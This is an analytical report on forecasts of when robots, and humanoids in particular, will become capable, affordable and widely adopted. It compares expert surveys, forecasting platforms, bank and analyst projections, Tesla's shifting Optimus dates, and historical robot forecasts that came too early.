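The journalist Timothy B. Lee expects production to grow much more slowly. In a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*), he estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human-like abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair.

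One of Lee's examples is Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver meals along pavements. Lee saw them at a university six years earlier and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human assistance and thin profits slowed its expansion. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but Lee expects the company to need years more to build enough cars and get permission to run them.

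Lee's stronger argument is about durability. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however well it handles objects. Short lifespans also make a large fleet harder to build. Keeping 100 million robots working takes about 33 million new ones a year if each lasts three years, and 100 million if each lasts one.

Cotra replies that companies already make thousands of humanoid bodies, and she thinks poor software is the main reason they aren't useful. If she is right, better software could make robots useful when production is already growing, and a forecaster could extrapolate the production trend, as people do for solar panels. Lee agrees that manufacturing becomes quite predictable once it is under way, but he doubts that today's bodies are good enough for that trend to have begun.

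Tesla's experience so far gives both some support. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk blames the delay on the robot's hands, durability and AI.

Lee's range is also closer to Epoch AI's than it looks, because he starts counting earlier. His 10 to 20 years include turning a prototype into something reliable and cheap to repair, while Denain and Rivière start only when customers already want the robot. If output were 7 million a year at the end of 2030 and doubled every year, the total built would reach 100 million in 2034, between six and seven years after the shock. If output were 2 million a year at that point and grew 30% a year, the total would reach 100 million in about 2040. Adding a few years of engineering before the shock would put the first case near the bottom of Lee's range and the second well inside it.

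### Robots that build robots

Useful robots could also work in robot factories, and the robots they make might speed up production further. Todd points out that they could build more factories around the clock. He guesses that if a superintelligent AI were also in charge, production might grow 2 to 10 times faster than in any past expansion. Denain and Rivière leave this feedback out of their numbers because it would matter only after companies had put many capable robots to work, but they agree it would shorten later stages.

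Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a humanoid takes 500 hours of human work to build, including the work needed for its parts and its share of a new factory. The robot in the earlier factory example does about 1,900 hours' worth of human work a year, so it could supply the labour for nearly four more robots annually. If every new robot also built robots, there would be enough labour for their number to grow almost fivefold each year, though no robots would be left for customers.

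But labour probably isn't what limits production at first. Denain and Rivière's staffing figures imply that a plant would need only about 8 to 24 hours of work per robot, so replacing those workers would free few resources. Robots would help more by making gear-cutting machines or speeding up construction, which require wider skills than carrying boxes. At Liuzhou, UBTech's own robots stack, load and move goods alongside human staff, according to Gasgoo. This saves some labour but wouldn't ease a shortage of reducers.

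A shortage of chips could also limit production. On the Tesla call, Musk said the company would not have enough AI chips to expand Optimus production without its own chip factory. He was promoting that factory, but robot makers would indeed have to compete with data centres for advanced chips, and robots cannot quickly build a chip plant.

### Why prices could stay high

The delay caused by limited supply depends on how suddenly robots become useful. If they improve gradually and become economical for one type of job at a time, factories can grow along with demand and buyers may hardly notice a shortage. If they improve suddenly, many buyers would face a long wait. Some of the first robots may also never reach customers. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says the first Optimus robots will go to the company's own training centre to collect data.

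During a shortage, the price depends on what the most eager buyers will pay, and it can stay high long after production costs have fallen. In the earlier factory example, the robot saved $35,000 a year for three years, so a factory that pays $30 an hour for labour could pay up to about $105,000 for an installed robot. For a factory that pays $20 an hour, the limit is about $48,000. If makers can build only enough robots for the factories that pay $30 an hour, they have little reason to charge much less than $105,000, even if a robot costs $15,000 to make and install. Competition would not lower the price much while every maker was already selling all it could build.

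Households would probably be the last to get robots. The home robot in the earlier example was worth less than $20,000 even with each hour of chores valued at $30, so factories would outbid households for any robot that could do both jobs. A forecast of when home robots will become affordable could therefore be several years too early if it considered only production costs.

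## What experts, forecasting platforms, analysts and companies now predict

Limits on production matter only once robots are worth buying. Predictions of when that will happen, or something close to it, range from the end of 2026 to the next century. Much of that range comes from people being asked different questions.

### AI researchers and a pile of laundry

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. It asked when AI would reach 32 milestones, three of them physical, and put each milestone to a few dozen of the researchers.

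| Task | Standard | Years until a 50% chance | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | As well and as fast as the median clothing-shop employee | 5.6 | Early 2022 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | From the instructions, with non-specialised robot hardware | 8.4 | Late 2024 |
| Run 5 km through a city | A two-legged robot beats the fastest humans | 11.8 | Early 2028 |

The date forecast for laundry passed without such a robot. In early 2026, Physical Intelligence's machine still took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans. But the researchers were predicting when the task would be feasible, which in the 2023 version of the survey meant that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The forecast is hard to score because nobody knows what a laboratory could have done if it had put all its effort into the task.

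Later surveys predicted similar waits, even though they were taken years later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes answers from 2019, when the median estimate for laundry was five years. Only three people answered, and their estimates ranged from two to ten years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 and collected about 250 estimates for each task. The respondents gave laundry at least even odds within ten years. They put wiring a new house, which requires working in cramped and unfamiliar spaces, 17 years away.

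These surveys also asked about all work at once, using two similar definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and "full automation of labor" exists when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions include manual work and cost, so the date when either is met comes close to a break-even date for the whole economy. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

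Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. They suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may predict adoption even though they were told not to. The researchers who were asked about occupations had also just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made automation seem harder.

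The researchers' forecasts also depended on how they were asked to answer. Half estimated when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing, and their answers came to 17 years. The other half gave the chance that it would exist within a fixed number of years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. This difference was larger than the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the combined date moved 13 years earlier over a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts for the 32 individual tasks in both surveys moved by only one year on average.

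Machine-learning researchers may also know little about gearboxes and grippers. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues cite, asked roboticists and AI experts almost the same question about machine intelligence. The median answer was 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among AI experts. This small difference suggests that roboticists had no special reason for pessimism, or at least none that affected their answers to such a broad question.

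According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026. Its answers therefore predate nearly all the robot foundation models that now fold clothes and pack boxes.

Newer panels often leave out manual work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence by non-physical tasks only and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, expected this agreement in 2050. That is three years later than the date forecast in 2023 for machines that do everything, including plumbing, for less than a person costs. The panel was predicting a majority opinion, which could lag behind the technology,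 but the comparison still shows that a date from one survey is a poor guide to a date from another.

### How much housework machines could do

*The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) asked much more specific questions. Between September 2020 and June 2021, 65 experts in Britain and Japan estimated how much of the time spent on each of 17 domestic tasks could be automated in five and ten years. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. All but eight of the experts changed theirs.

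| Task | Automatable in 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Washing dishes | 33% | 47% |
| Cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Cooking | 32% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Caring for an adult | 24% | 35% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 27% | 39% |

Shopping ranks first because any use of AI counted as automation, including an app that reorders milk without a robot. The figures for dishes and folding are more relevant to robots. The five-year forecast period ended between late 2025 and mid-2026, when companies could show robots folding T-shirts but few households could buy one. Whether a third of folding time was "automatable" by then depends on whether a slow laboratory robot counts.

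Individual experts' averages for the ten-year question ranged from 9% to 72%. British men expected the most automation (46%) and Japanese men the least (35%). Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest, as one possible interpretation, that Japanese men do so little housework that they see little demand for machines to do it. People in corporate laboratories and start-ups expected less automation (35%) than people on the business side, such as investors and marketers (42%). The sample is too small to generalise from, but it would make sense for people who have tried to build the machines to be more cautious.

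The researchers asked only about technical feasibility, but many of the experts couldn't or wouldn't separate it from other considerations. One wrote that most manual tasks can be automated in suitable surroundings and that the real obstacle is cost. That expert in effect rejected the question of when robots will be capable of the tasks and answered one about break-even instead.

### A price question that a useless robot could settle

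The forecasting platform Metaculus combines its users' estimates of how likely events are. In October 2025, the combined forecast was a 45% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be commercially available for less than $20,000 before 2030. By July 2026, the forecast had risen to 74%, with 112 forecasters taking part.

Price is no longer much of an obstacle. Unitree's G1 and Weave's Isaac 1 already sell for well under $20,000, and Metaculus users list low prices among the reasons for a high probability. They also list uncertainty about the rules for deciding whether the answer is yes. Vague rules can make a yes more likely because they leave room for a generous reading of "general-purpose" and "learning".

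Suppose a company sells a $19,000 robot that watches a video of someone wiping a table and then wipes tables at a twentieth of human speed. That could well be enough for the question to resolve yes. If the robot's hours, upkeep and quality matched those in the earlier home example, its work would cost nearly $150 per human-equivalent hour. A $60,000 factory robot that kept up with a person and did the work for $11 an hour would not count, because its price is too high. The question is about the price date, which could come years before or after the break-even date.

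Questions about sales are somewhat better, since a sale requires a willing buyer. In October 2025, the forecast for *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was 3.47 million before 2031, counting only humanoids for domestic tasks. Only 23 people had contributed. Companies shipped about 38,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint, and few went to homes.

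Another Metaculus page, *Laborers and Movers*, has forecasts of how employment in those jobs will change by 2027, 2030 and 2035. A company's announcement can't resolve such a question, but employment could also change for reasons other than robots, such as a recession or a better conveyor belt. One forecaster, Yann Riviere, comments that eliminating seven million jobs would take "a lot of robots". If each robot replaced one worker, it would take seven million robots, a full year's output at the rate that Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the end of 2030 after a jump in demand.

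### Banks and market analysts

Analysts mostly forecast unit sales of humanoid robots and the revenue from them. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Bank of America's figures. I-Connect007 reports figures from the research firm Berg Insight, and Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid robot revenue to reach $15 billion by 2035* (2026) reports figures from Interact Analysis. Activant Capital, an investment firm, includes Goldman Sachs's forecast in its essay *Robots* (2026). Morgan Stanley's forecast comes from *Market Intelligence* by Robots in Life, a website that collects such numbers and is a weaker source than the others.

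| Analyst | Forecast for 2026 | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 90,000 humanoids | 1.2 million a year in 2030; 3 billion in use in 2060 |
| Berg Insight | 16,000 | 26 million a year, worth $554 billion, in 2040 |
| Interact Analysis | | Over 700,000 a year, worth $15 billion, in 2035 |
| Goldman Sachs | | $38 billion in 2035 |
| Morgan Stanley | | Over 1 billion in use, in a $5 trillion market, in 2050 |

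Berg Insight's forecast for 2026 already looks too low, and Bank of America's looks too high. The lowest of the three counts for the first half of the year, 19,100, is above Berg Insight's number for the whole year. To reach Bank of America's 90,000, makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third. Berg Insight may be leaving out many of the small, cheap models, because its market value for 2026 works out at about $56,000 per humanoid, more than twice Unitree's average price in 2025.

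Analysts largely agree about robot prices from the 2030s onward but disagree about how many robots people will want. Dividing forecast market value by the forecast number of robots gives about $21,000 per robot for both Interact Analysis's 2035 forecast and Berg Insight's 2040 forecast. Bank of America expects more humanoids in 2030 than the minimum that Interact Analysis expects in 2035. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) puts assembly and supply-chain work alone at $45 billion to $113 billion in 2035, at least three times Interact Analysis's figure for the entire market.

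Small changes in assumed growth produce gaps of this size. Berg Insight's numbers imply growth of about 70% a year for 14 years, from 16,000 robots a year to 26 million in 2040. At 50% a year, the 2040 figure would be 4.7 million.

The same bank's forecasts can also change quickly. In early 2024, Goldman Sachs raised its forecast of spending on robots in 2035 to $38 billion, more than six times the $6 billion it had projected little over a year earlier. A revision that large shows how uncertain these forecasts are, because nothing that happened in robotics in 2023 could have justified such a precise estimate of spending in 2035.

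Bank of America's longest forecast rests largely on ageing populations and labour shortages. These are fairly predictable, but a need for workers doesn't mean robots will be able to do the work. If each humanoid lasted ten years, keeping the forecast 3 billion in use would also require building 300 million a year, more than three times the number of cars the world now makes. Even the bank's estimate of present costs is uncertain. It put the parts of a Chinese humanoid at $35,000 in 2025, when Unitree was producing its average humanoid for $9,000.

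The bank expects factories and warehouses to adopt humanoids first, with most home use decades away. Its forecast implies total shipments of about 2.4 million humanoids of all kinds from 2026 to 2030, assuming steady growth. That is a million fewer than the Metaculus forecast for domestic humanoids alone.

Sales forecasts can come true without robots replacing much labour. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) reports that real-world use grew by only 10% in 2025, while production grew tenfold.

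Company valuations also reflect investors' forecasts. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion when it had shipped about 150 robots. Activant Capital calculates that to justify this valuation by 2028 or 2029, Figure would need to rent out about 215,000 robots at $1,000 a month each. Its factory has reached a rate of one robot an hour, at which building that many would take almost 25 years. Investors may only be betting on a small chance of a very large success, so the valuation doesn't mean they expect this outcome.

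### Rodney Brooks: decades, and probably wheels

Brooks, whose argument about touch came up earlier, is unusual in publishing dated predictions and checking them every year. In January 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040. For a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter, he gave earliest dates of 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one.

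This format avoids much of the confusion in the surveys because it separates capability from price and allows nine years between them. However, the "no earlier than 2030" limit would still count as correct if dexterous hands arrived in 2060, so only the hoped-for date of 2040 gives any indication of how late they might be.

Brooks is even more sceptical about humanoids. Lichtenberg reports that Brooks called Elon Musk's vision of domestic robots "pure fantasy thinking" and expects successful robots to have wheels and not look human. A wheeled robot that did the housework would fit his prediction and satisfy most householders, but it would not count in any of the analysts' humanoid forecasts. Brooks also argues that technologies such as household electricity, air travel and container shipping each took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. His argument concerns the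 last stage of adoption, and many individual buyers saved money with containers much earlier.

### Forty years between Cotra and Lee

In the conversation from the previous section, Cotra and Lee debated "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems with enough robots, mines, factories and power plants to keep growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving.

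Robots could be economical long before this. Lee expects machines to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or fixing it when it breaks. That might save a factory a great deal of money, but it wouldn't make the factory self-sufficient. Lee points out that the remaining work is spread around the world. For example, somebody has to be at a particular mine in Chile when its machines need help. He estimates that this work would require well over thousands of people, perhaps tens of millions.

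Part of the gap between Cotra and Lee has little to do with robots. Cotra thinks highly intelligent AI might invent tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves, while Lee thinks such technology could take decades to develop. They also disagree about how much unwritten know-how would hold AI back. Lee doubts that AI could run a chip factory from textbooks if all the experienced staff vanished. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on those jobs by then, because it is profitable, or that AI will be able to learn them by trial and error.

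Cotra and Lee agree much more on what would change their minds. Cotra would like to see one graph of how fast robot hands are improving and another of how many humanoids companies make, and she would push her dates back if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. He says a rapid rise in the number would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots had poor hands, because people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs. Shipments have risen four- or fivefold in a year, but most of those robots dance, greet visitors or collect data, so he could reasonably say that this is not yet the rise he meant.

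### Ninety per cent by the end of 2026

The boldest prediction, and the one with the nearest date, comes from Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis*. He wrote at the start of 2026 that robots could handle objects at human speed, with at least 90% general-purpose reliability in the real world, by the end of the year. ("One nine" is engineers' shorthand for 90%.) He argued that developers had many ways to improve robots at once, including simulation, internet video and extra computing while the robot works. For example, the home-robot company 1X had used only 900 hours of first-person video of people and 70 hours of teleoperation, and he thought it could increase some of these sources more than a hundredfold within the year.

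With less than a month left before the prediction's deadline, no broad public test has shown results close to what it described. The best model in RoboDojo's real-robot trials succeeded 12.8% of the time in July. Someone determined to call the prediction correct could cite GEN-1's 99% success rate on tasks its makers picked. Rintamaki concedes that existing ways of measuring the claim are primitive, so people may never agree on whether it came true.

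If the prediction did come true, a 90% success rate might be enough to save money in some jobs. The factory robot from the earlier example, working at human speed on 100 operations an hour, would fail ten times an hour. If each failure takes two minutes to fix, one supervisor can look after three robots, and the cost is about $19 per human-equivalent hour, well below the $30 for a worker. But if every failure also ruins a $5 part, the cost rises to about $75. A robot with a 90% success rate could therefore be economical for folding towels but far too expensive for assembling electronics.

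### Tesla's moving date

No company has made more public promises about a humanoid robot than Tesla. Musk gave the first dates in this table at two Tesla "AI Day" events and on an earnings call.

| Date | Promise or target | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one walking in September 2022 |
| September 2022 | A price probably below $20,000; customers able to get one in three to five years | Not on sale; the five years end in September 2027 |
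| April 2024 | Sales outside Tesla by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2025 | About 5,000 robots in 2025 | About 150 shipped, according to Activant Capital |
| March 2026 | Public sales by the end of 2027, as Lichtenberg reports | Not yet due |
| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2026 | Large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet due |

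The last row comes from EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*. Tesla kept its first promise, to build a prototype, but missed the later ones that have come due, which required robots in quantity or for customers.

In April 2024, the target for outside sales was about 20 months away. Thirty months later, in October 2026, it was still about 14 months away. If the gap kept closing at that rate, deliveries would begin in 2032. That estimate is weak because it rests on only two points, and the target of late 2027 held steady from March to October 2026. But the promise may have narrowed during those months. In March, Musk was aiming for sales to the public. In October, Lambert reports, the first customers were to be companies with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work.

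The reasons for the delay are more informative than the dates. Musk named the hand as the main hardware problem, because fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects yet survive constant wear without healing as skin does. A Tesla engineer added that the company still doubted the reliability of its custom gears. Musk also said the robot must not wear out after a month of use. A $20,000 robot that lasted only one month of two-shift days would be uneconomical, because it would cost $60 per running hour before upkeep or supervision.

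The AI is unfinished as well. Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars but has no such fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them for its training centre, the "Optimus Academy". Its first large production run is thus partly meant to make the robot useful, which is risky if the hand design is still changing. Lambert thinks XPeng and Boston Dynamics are at least as far along and says that every humanoid company faces the same three problems. If so, Tesla's date is worth watching as a rough guide to the industry, even for people who no longer believe Musk's schedules.

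### Why the dates differ so much

Different definitions explain some of the widest gaps between forecasts. A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect a $20,000 robot that learns from video before 2030, break-even in some warehouses soon afterwards, useful home robots in the late 2030s and self-sufficient AI in 2075. Averaging those dates would be meaningless because they refer to different events. Definitions don't explain every gap, though, because Bank of America and Interact Analysis disagree while forecasting roughly the same thing.

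Many of the remaining differences come from the choice of reference class, the past cases a forecaster treats as similar. Cotra expects physical skills to develop the way language models' skills did, with training on a very broad range of tasks producing many abilities at about the same time. Lee starts from the slow spread of delivery robots and driverless taxis, and Brooks from electricity and container shipping. Progress from GPT-3 to capable coding agents took about five years, while Brooks's examples took more than fifty, so the choice of reference class can determine a forecast before the forecaster considers any evidence about robots.

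Incentives also affect predictions, most obviously at companies that need investors and staff. Musk gains from predicting an early date and loses little when he misses it. Market analysts sell research about growing industries, so they have a reason to predict growth. But enthusiasm can have the same effect as a financial interest. The Metaculus users had no robots or reports to sell, yet their forecast for domestic humanoids was higher than the bank's for all humanoids.

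Experts also disagree about facts, such as whether software or bodies hold humanoids back. Cotra blames software and Lee blames the bodies, so they could make different predictions about the same robot. If Cotra is right, downloading a better model could make thousands of existing robots worth having, but if Lee is right, their fingers would still break. Tesla's list of problems includes both software and bodies, so it doesn't clearly support either view.

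A better-worded question would at least expose these disagreements. One example is whether, before 2031, a hundred employers with no stake in a robot maker will each reorder, at full price, a robot that does three or more different handling jobs. Robots on wheels would count, but cheap toys, subsidised pilots and filmed demonstrations would not.

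## Forecasts that came too early

Most of the dates in the last section are still in the future. Many older forecast dates have passed, and a good number of the people who made those forecasts expected robots far too soon. Some overestimated what the machines could do, while others were roughly right about that but wrong about installation costs, buyers or competitors.

### Household robots by 1988

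*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) surveyed 82 experts for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. About half worked for RAND or advised it. The experts formed six panels, including one on automation, and each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart. Researchers used this approach, called the Delphi method, almost sixty years later to ask about housework.

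In the first round, the experts suggested possible developments. In the second, they divided 100 percentage points among future periods for each development, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert gave it an even chance of happening. The last two rounds were for feedback and revision.

The automation panel's median date for widespread use of robots "for refuse collection, as household slaves, as sewer inspectors" was 1988. Across the whole survey, the middle half of the answers typically spanned about as many years as the median expert expected to wait, with a third of the span before the median date and the rest after it. For a median date of 1988, that range would be 1980 to 2004. Some panels also gave the year by which they felt 90% sure an event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-odds year, which would be about 2007 in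 this case. Shops were selling robot vacuum cleaners by then, but nothing that could do general housework.

According to Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, the experts correctly foresaw automatic translation but expected the world population to reach 8 billion only in 2100, about 80 years too late. They also wrongly expected robot servants to arrive before automated highways and car autopilots. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, while household robots still need remote operators.

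The wording of the question was part of the problem. Gordon and Helmer admitted that many of their questions were ambiguous and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for a gradual development. One expert could have taken "widespread use of robot services" to mean a few thousand sewer robots, and another a robot in every kitchen. Gordon and Helmer's summary lists "many menial robot services" as part of the world of 2000, but household robots as a conceivable feature of 2100.

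Small differences in wording could also change the answers. One item concerned a machine that "comprehends" IQ tests and scores above 150. After Gordon and Helmer explained that the machine only had to answer the questions, the median date moved from 1995 to 1990, and the late end of the middle range of answers moved from 2025 to 2000. The experts had also seen one another's views by then, so the new wording may not explain the whole change.

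Repeated questioning brought the experts' answers closer together. The middle range of answers typically shrank by three eighths, though by only about a quarter on the automation panel. But a group can move closer to agreement without becoming more accurate. Ten years later, another RAND report, *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), concluded that the conventional Delphi method was unreliable and that nobody had validated it scientifically.

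### Automatic factories by 1985

A 1970s survey by the International Institution for Production Engineering Research avoided one of RAND's problems by asking production engineers, who knew the field well. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) quotes a summary of the survey. The engineers reached good agreement on 94 future developments, 24 of which pointed to automatic factories run by computers well before 2000.

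The median forecast was that software for automating and optimising every step in making a part would be in wide use by 1980, and that a central computer would run complete manufacturing plants automatically by 1985. By 1990, more than half of new machine tools would belong to larger systems that passed parts from station to station without human help.

*Robots: Ours Are Smarter; Theirs Sell Better* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 1987) reported that American carmakers were still having trouble getting individual robots to work in their plants. Baudin criticises the engineers for expecting one central computer to do everything, when smaller computers were already taking over industrial control. He adds that the summary's author worked for a machine-tool company and seemed to equate manufacturing with metalworking.

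The engineers' familiarity with the machines may even have misled them. Someone who knows how to automate each step of cutting a part can easily underestimate the tasks between the steps, which still require people on site.

### The American robot boom

Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, estimated that about 7,000 robots were in use in American factories at the end of 1982. Most of them welded, painted or moved parts, and the car industry was the main user.

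Popular forecasts had little to do with this small base. One author warned that 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, and about as many service workers, would probably lose their existing jobs as robots spread and production moved abroad, with many of these losses coming in the mid to late 1980s. Two others predicted up to 1.5 million robot technicians in the United States by 1990, and *Newsweek* printed an estimate of 800,000 jobs in robot production.

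Hunt and Hunt rejected these numbers because even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots by 1990, so 1.5 million technicians would mean ten for every robot. They also noted that a robot industry with 800,000 workers would be larger than the American motor industry.

For their own forecast, they estimated how many robots car factories and other manufacturers would use for each kind of job, such as welding or loading machines. They arrived at 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990, depending partly on how fast the economy grew. They expected these robots to eliminate 100,000 to 200,000 jobs, or about two per robot, and to create 32,000 to 64,000.

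The forecasters refused to name a single figure because small differences in the growth rate greatly change the total. Starting from 6,800 robots, growth of 30% a year for eight years gives about 55,000, while growth of 40% gives about 100,000.

Shipments allow a rough check on the outcome. American companies shipped about 20,600 robots from 1983 to 1986, which would bring the total to about 27,600 by the end of 1986. Some observers expected sales to fall by as much as 30% in 1987. If sales fell that much and stayed there, the total would have reached about 45,000 by the end of 1990. If they had stayed at their 1986 level, it would have been about 52,000. These totals include robots that were later scrapped and may leave out some imports.

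The table compares forecasts that Hunt and Hunt collected, and their own, with the estimate of 45,000.

| Forecaster | Robots in US factories in 1990 | Forecast divided by 45,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.1–2.2 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 1.7–2.2 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 2.1 |
| Laura Conigliaro, Prudential-Bache | 122,000 | 2.7 |
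| Delphi survey by the University of Michigan and the Society of Manufacturing Engineers | 150,000 | 3.3 |
| Joseph Engelberger, head of the robot maker Unimation | 150,000 | 3.3 |

Every forecast was probably too high, although the low end of Hunt and Hunt's range was close. Commercial interest can't fully explain the errors. Engelberger sold robots, but as many as 90% of the people in the Delphi survey worked for companies that used them, and their forecast was just as high as his. The trade association had an obvious reason to exaggerate, yet its forecast was more accurate than both.

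General Motors (GM) planned to increase its robots from 302 in 1980 to 14,000 in 1990. It would install 64% of them after 1985, or 1,800 a year, equal to nearly 30% of the robots American companies shipped in 1986. The plan included 5,000 assembly robots, up from 17 in 1980, but Hunt and Hunt thought most assembly work was still far too complex for robots. Much of the planned growth therefore depended on machines that did not yet work well enough, as it does in Tesla's plans for Optimus.

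Hunt and Hunt were more cautious than others partly because they looked at how numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, had spread. Adoption of these tools had also been slower than people expected, because they needed programmers, cost too much for many small firms, and paid off only for certain kinds of work. American factories had 8,100 of them in 1965 and 26,700 eight years later. At that pace, 7,000 robots would have grown to only about 23,000 by 1990, roughly half the estimated total. A forecast based on machine tools would therefore have avoided the industry's overoptimism but been much too low.

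During the boom, researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University also asked 16 companies which jobs robots could do, and concluded that by 2025 robots might conceivably replace almost all machine operators in manufacturing. Hunt and Hunt objected that this measured what robots could do in theory and ignored how many robots anyone would buy. That year has passed, and factories still employ millions of machine operators.

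### Why sales stalled

Shipments doubled between 1983 and 1985 and then stopped growing. The figures below come from the trade association's data in the Chicago Fed's account.

| | 1983 | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots shipped | 3,060 | 5,137 | 6,209 | 6,219 |
| Average value per robot | $63,000 | $65,000 | $71,000 | $71,000 |

Carmakers had caused much of the rise by modernising their plants, and much of the stall by cutting their spending. Many found the new machines hard to use. Unforeseen problems in getting robots running often reduced the productivity gains that had justified buying them. The number of American robot makers fell from 75 in 1984 to 60 in 1986.

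The average price of a robot did not fall, so it gave buyers no reason to come back. The total number of robots that American factories had bought roughly quadrupled between the end of 1982 and the end of 1986. A forecaster using an experience curve with a learning rate of 20% would have expected those two doublings to cut the price by 36%. Instead, the average value per robot rose by 12% between 1983 and 1986, roughly in line with inflation. Later robots may have been better, and the value of shipments may include software and other equipment, so the cost of a given robot could still have fallen.

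The Chicago Fed also blamed American designers for building robots that were too complicated. The designers tried to imitate the way people work, and their robots were often expensive and needed frequent maintenance. Japanese and European companies sold simpler, cheaper machines. By 1987, imports made up an estimated 40% of the robots Americans bought, and some American firms had given up making basic robots and were adding software and cameras to Japanese ones. Many American robot engineers instead blamed manufacturers for being too timid about using the early machines.

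Hunt and Hunt had expected several of these difficulties. Companies could not find enough engineers who understood robots, and they typically wanted their money back within two or three years. Users warned that robots took longer than expected to start working, which delayed the savings on wages.

The robot also accounted for less than half of the total cost. A typical installation for loading a machine cost $125,000, of which the robot was $55,000. The rest covered expenses such as conveyors, safety rails, programming and lost production during start-up. In a $2.5 million welding line with twelve robots, the robots made up 34% of the cost.

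### Later promises

Robots became cheaper and more capable after the 1980s, but companies and governments continued to set dates and targets that they missed.

| Project | Promise | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's home-robot plan, 2006 | A robot in every household between 2015 and 2020 | Roughly that of a personal computer | Few homes had any robot except a vacuum cleaner |
| Baxter, from Rethink Robotics, 2012 | A two-armed factory robot that ordinary staff could train | $22,000 | The company closed in 2018 |
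| Laundroid, from Seven Dreamers, 2015 | A cabinet that folds and sorts a family's laundry | About $16,000 | The company went bankrupt in 2019 |
| FoldiMate, 2016 | A machine that folds clothes after a person clips them on | About $980 | The company closed in 2021 without delivering one |
| Foxconn, 2011 | A million robots within three years | $20,000–$25,000 each | About 40,000 by 2016 |
| Adidas Speedfactory, 2016 | Highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States | Not published | Both had closed by 2020 |

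South Korea's information ministry imagined robots that would pass on messages, teach children English and keep an eye on the house. Computers elsewhere on the network would do most of the processing to keep the robots cheap. Engineers could build such robots, but the ministry misjudged what families would want from them. None of these tasks required hands, or even a body, and people who already owned a smartphone or tablet could soon use it for most of them.

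Baxter had a clearer purpose, which was to bring automation to small factories. Rodney Brooks, who is now very sceptical about humanoids, founded its maker, Rethink Robotics, with that aim. A worker could teach Baxter a job by moving its arms, and it needed no safety cage. Its price, spread over 6,000 running hours, came to less than $4 an hour. If it worked at a quarter of a person's speed, doing an hour of human work would cost about $15, not counting upkeep or supervision.

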